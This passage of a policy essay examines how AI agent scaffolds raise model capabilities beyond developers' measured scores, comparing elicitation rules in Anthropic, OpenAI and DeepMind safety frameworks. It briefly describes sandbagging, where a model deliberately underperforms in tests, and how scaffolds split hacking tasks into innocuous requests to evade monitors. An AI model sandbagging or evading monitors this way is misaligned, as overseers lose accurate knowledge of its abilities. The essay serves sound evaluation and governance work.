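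Equal scores in one scaffold don't guarantee equal scores in another, though. Suppose the reference model scores 40 in the developer's scaffold and 45 in the best public one. A new model could also score 40 in the developer's scaffold but 58 in the public one. Based on the developer's scores, the new model would look about as safe as the reference model, and the developer could then skip the outside evaluators who might have tried the public scaffold.

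On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 looked much weaker than Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, yet it solved nearly every task in Codex.

The Code's general rules on evaluation also apply to these benchmarks, and developers must allow a wide margin for measurement error. A careful developer would therefore run both models in several scaffolds before claiming the exemption, since testing them only in its usual scaffold could easily lead it to claim the exemption by mistake.

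### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's policy has become less specific about elicitation since 2023. In the table, "effective compute" combines training computation with improvements in algorithms.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation | Specific methods, such as spending 1% of compute on it | Match realistic attackers | No specific duty |
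| Margin | 6× buffer in effective compute | Headroom for widely accessible enhancements | No specific margin |
| Timing | Every three months | After 4× effective compute or six months of enhancements | Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". An enhancement was widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Codex and the open-source scaffolds would count. XBOW's private platform probably wouldn't, although that kind of scaffold might add the most to a model's hacking ability.

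Testers had to evaluate versions of the model without safety training and consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it and apply stronger safeguards.

Anthropic didn't always follow its written rules. An October 2024 review, included in its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason in steps. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish the 6× buffer. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. Still, the specific rules made it possible to identify these failures.

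Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, uses the word "elicitation" only in its list of past changes. The company now promises to produce Risk Reports that cover its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

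Anthropic may still be trying to elicit its models' best performance. It brought in XBOW to help assess Mythos Preview around March, after the rewrite. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. But outsiders no longer have a written standard for elicitation to hold the company to. A third party reviews roughly once a year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments, which no longer include a specific duty on elicitation.

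Outside experts who review a Risk Report could criticise weak elicitation. However, the policy makes this review automatic only when a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research. A trust that oversees the company can also request one.

Under-elicitation now matters less for one threshold. Anthropic plans to maintain its protections against help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, so a low score on tests of that ability should no longer leave a model without those protections. A low score could still matter for novel weapons and for automated research. None of the policy's four thresholds specifically covers hacking.

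### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework defines some of its thresholds by what a model can do with tools. For example, a "tool-augmented" model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework also calls for tests with the best scaffolds available at the time, but it doesn't specify how far a model's real ability might exceed its measured score.

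The framework has a stricter rule for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse in tests than in real use. If testers can't overcome the sandbagging, OpenAI can use a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability. Applying the same rule to weak scaffolds would favour an estimate of 63 or higher in the invented example.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a margin can work in practice, because the company began to act before it was sure the model had reached the Critical level. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger safeguards, citing a security incident involving Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that the model might reach that level. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, which OpenAI based on what the model could do "with the right tools and access".

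The company also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, adds a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). These changes mainly concern containment and monitoring, so they could limit the harm from an ability that testers missed, but they don't make testers more likely to find it.

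OpenAI explains in a separate document how its practices fit the EU Code and California's frontier AI law. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for both. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the document requires an update if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. An outside firm's new scaffold could trigger an update if OpenAI learns about it.

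Google DeepMind built a margin into the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Its tests have "alert thresholds", set low enough that a model should trigger a warning before it can reach a dangerous level between rounds of testing. Testers also aim to give the model the kind of scaffolding people will probably build around it. If progress speeds up, the company can lower the alert thresholds or test more often.

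### Forecasting gains from later scaffolds

A margin for scaffolds that don't exist yet depends on a forecast of how much they will improve a model. Anthropic attempted such a forecast with its original buffer of six times the effective compute, but the Epoch AI study of post-training enhancements suggests that the buffer was too small. All six techniques in the earlier table had an estimated compute-equivalent gain above 9 on at least one benchmark, so a single new technique could have exceeded the buffer.

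That comparison probably overstates the problem, because the estimates are old and come from particular benchmarks, while the buffer was meant to cover general improvement. Still, a buffer large enough for general improvement can be too small for the one task that matters for a threshold.

Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer because it didn't consider the science of evaluations mature enough to support a precise figure. Under version 2.2, staff instead had to estimate informally how far widely available elicitation techniques would improve before the next round of tests, and how the model would then do on the same tasks. Anthropic counted six months of new techniques as grounds for retesting because it had no better measure of their effect.

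A forecast is more useful for a release decision if it gives probabilities. The developer in the example needs to know how likely a 12-point gain is before the next test. If its forecasters put the chance at 10%, the safeguards are worthwhile when a miss would cost more than nine times as much as a false alarm. If M is $2 billion, spending up to about $220 million on them would be justified. The developer can compare each forecast with the result of the next test to learn whether its forecasters usually underestimate gains.

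### Testing in outside scaffolds before launch

Developers can replace much of the guesswork with measurement by running the new model in other firms' scaffolds before release. If the model in the example scores 61 in one of them, it is above the threshold and the size of the margin no longer matters. If its best score is 52, the developer needs a margin only for untested scaffolds and later ones.

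Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and methods. That is twice as long as XBOW had with GPT-5.5, and long enough for some tuning.

Tests of dangerous abilities may also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which a developer will hesitate to give to an outside firm. The developer can run open-source scaffolds on its own computers. To test private scaffolds, the firm's staff could work at the developer's offices, although each company would have to trust the other with its secrets.

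OpenAI has started something similar with safety researchers. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators too. Evaluators with an employee's access can see whether a developer's elicitation is thorough, but they won't find the overhang unless somebody also brings in the outside scaffolds.

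### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first gives the model to a small group of vetted users and then expands access. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. The first users put the model into their existing scaffolds, so the developer can see what capabilities those scaffolds add while it still controls who has access.

A first stage of a few days is long enough to find the gains from swapping in a new model, but it would miss the gains from tuning the scaffold, which Cursor spends weeks doing. What the first stage reveals also depends on who the users are, because most customers don't test dangerous abilities.

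Anthropic has since gone further by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, November 30, 2026). A pause gives testers time to try many scaffolds, but it reduces the overhang only if they do. Meanwhile, scaffold makers will keep improving their products.

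### Retesting when scaffolds improve

Under the Code, a developer has to update its safety report if it has reason to believe its case for release no longer holds. The Code's examples include access to additional tools, more computation during use, and changes in how other products use the model. If the developer makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. If an outside firm's scaffold causes the change, the developer must finish the assessment within a "reasonable" time after it becomes aware of the problem, and customers may already be using the scaffold by then.

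The Code also requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions. But developers now release new models so quickly that the update may come too late. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra.

More frequent tests aren't necessarily better. In 2024, Anthropic completed one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. Testing every new scaffold is infeasible, since Codex alone has about 300 releases in six months.

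A developer could instead retest when there is evidence of a large improvement. In the example, where the measured score is 12 points below the threshold, the developer might decide in advance to retest whenever a new scaffold adds 6 points to the same model's score on a related public benchmark. This would catch public scaffolds that bring broad improvements, but not private scaffolds or ones that help only with hacking.

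### Monitoring after release

When people use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can look for dangerous requests, whatever scaffold they come from. Unlike tests, this monitoring can catch a scaffold the developer has never heard of. The developer can then block the user, add safeguards or withdraw the model.

Scaffolds can make monitoring harder by splitting a task into separate requests. One request might ask for a list of the programs on a server, another for an explanation of an error message, and a third for a short piece of code. Each looks like ordinary programming, so the monitor has to connect the requests, which may come from different accounts. Monitoring also tends to reveal an ability only after someone has started to use it.

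Samwald and colleagues list other ways to find out what a released model can do, including bug bounties, public leaderboards, and watching forums, software repositories and known malware. Developers must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as a reference model. This access is especially useful for finding an overhang because evaluators can use scaffolds that didn't exist at launch and don't have to work around refusals.

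### Why open-weight models leave fewer remedies

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Users run it on their own computers, so the developer can't see their requests or take the model back.

| Remedy | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test in outside scaffolds before launch | Yes | Yes |
| Staged release | Yes, and the developer can reverse it | Only until the weights are public |
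| Retest later | The result can lead to new safeguards or withdrawal | The result can only serve as a warning |
| Monitor use | Yes | Only through public evidence |

Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model to stop it from refusing requests. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic warned that it might be difficult or impossible for safeguards to pass its tests against misuse if the model's weights were public.

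The margin therefore has to cover every later scaffold, and any fine-tuning by attackers, for as long as people keep copies of the model. Suppose the developer in the example allows 15 points for the overhang at release and 7 for later scaffolds. An open-weight model would then have to score less than 38 in the pre-release tests to stay below the threshold of 60, even before any allowance for fine-tuning. The model that scored 48 might be acceptable on the developer's servers with good monitoring, but not as a download.

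Theft would put a hosted model in much the same position, so version 2.2 included headroom for that possibility as well.

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can delay their release, which the Code gives as one example of staged access. For the first few months, the developer would offer the model only through its own servers and see how much other people's scaffolds add to its capabilities. It could then publish the weights with a better estimate of the overhang, or decide not to publish them.

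Open weights have an advantage for research because they make it possible to hold the model fixed while changing the scaffold, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues did. Such studies help developers set their margins more accurately, but the results come too late to be of use for the model tested.

### Whether to build strong scaffolds early

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, suggests that people shouldn't avoid building good scaffolds just because a more capable model could later use them. He thought that sharing what language models and agents can do reduces the risk overall, even though it may attract more investment. If people neglect agents while the models keep improving, a later improvement in agents can produce a much larger jump in capability. He also thought that agents built from language models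 are relatively easy to oversee, because they work through steps that people can read.

An invented example shows the possible benefit and the possible drawback separately. A model scores 20 today without a good scaffold and improves by 10 points a year. A good scaffold adds 20 points, and the threshold is 60.

| Year | Scaffold built now | Scaffold built in year 3 | Built now, and models improve faster |
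| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 55 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 85 |

If developers build the scaffold now, the system reaches the threshold after two years, and everyone can anticipate this. If they wait until year 3, the system stays below the threshold for another year but jumps from 50 to 70 at once. After that, the two cases are the same, so building early gives up a year of lower capability in exchange for a more gradual rise and an earlier warning.

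The last column shows the main objection. Impressive agents may attract investment, and developers can use records of the agents' work to train better models. If these effects raise the rate of improvement from 10 points a year to 15, the system reaches the threshold after 16 months and scores 85 in year 3. People would get a warning but would have less time to respond to it.

How much an evaluator's scaffold would speed up progress depends on what others are already building. Companies update their coding scaffolds many times a week, so another scaffold from an evaluator would make little difference to investment or to what customers can do. The best hacking platforms are more often private, and a strong public one could give attackers abilities they lack. The case for publishing scaffolds early is therefore much stronger for general programming than for hacking.

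The warning also depends on keeping the scaffold up to date, because an old scaffold can limit a new model's performance. If evaluators build a strong scaffold in year 0 and never adapt it, scores in year 2 may stay below 60 even though the model can do better, and the evaluators will miss the threshold crossing.
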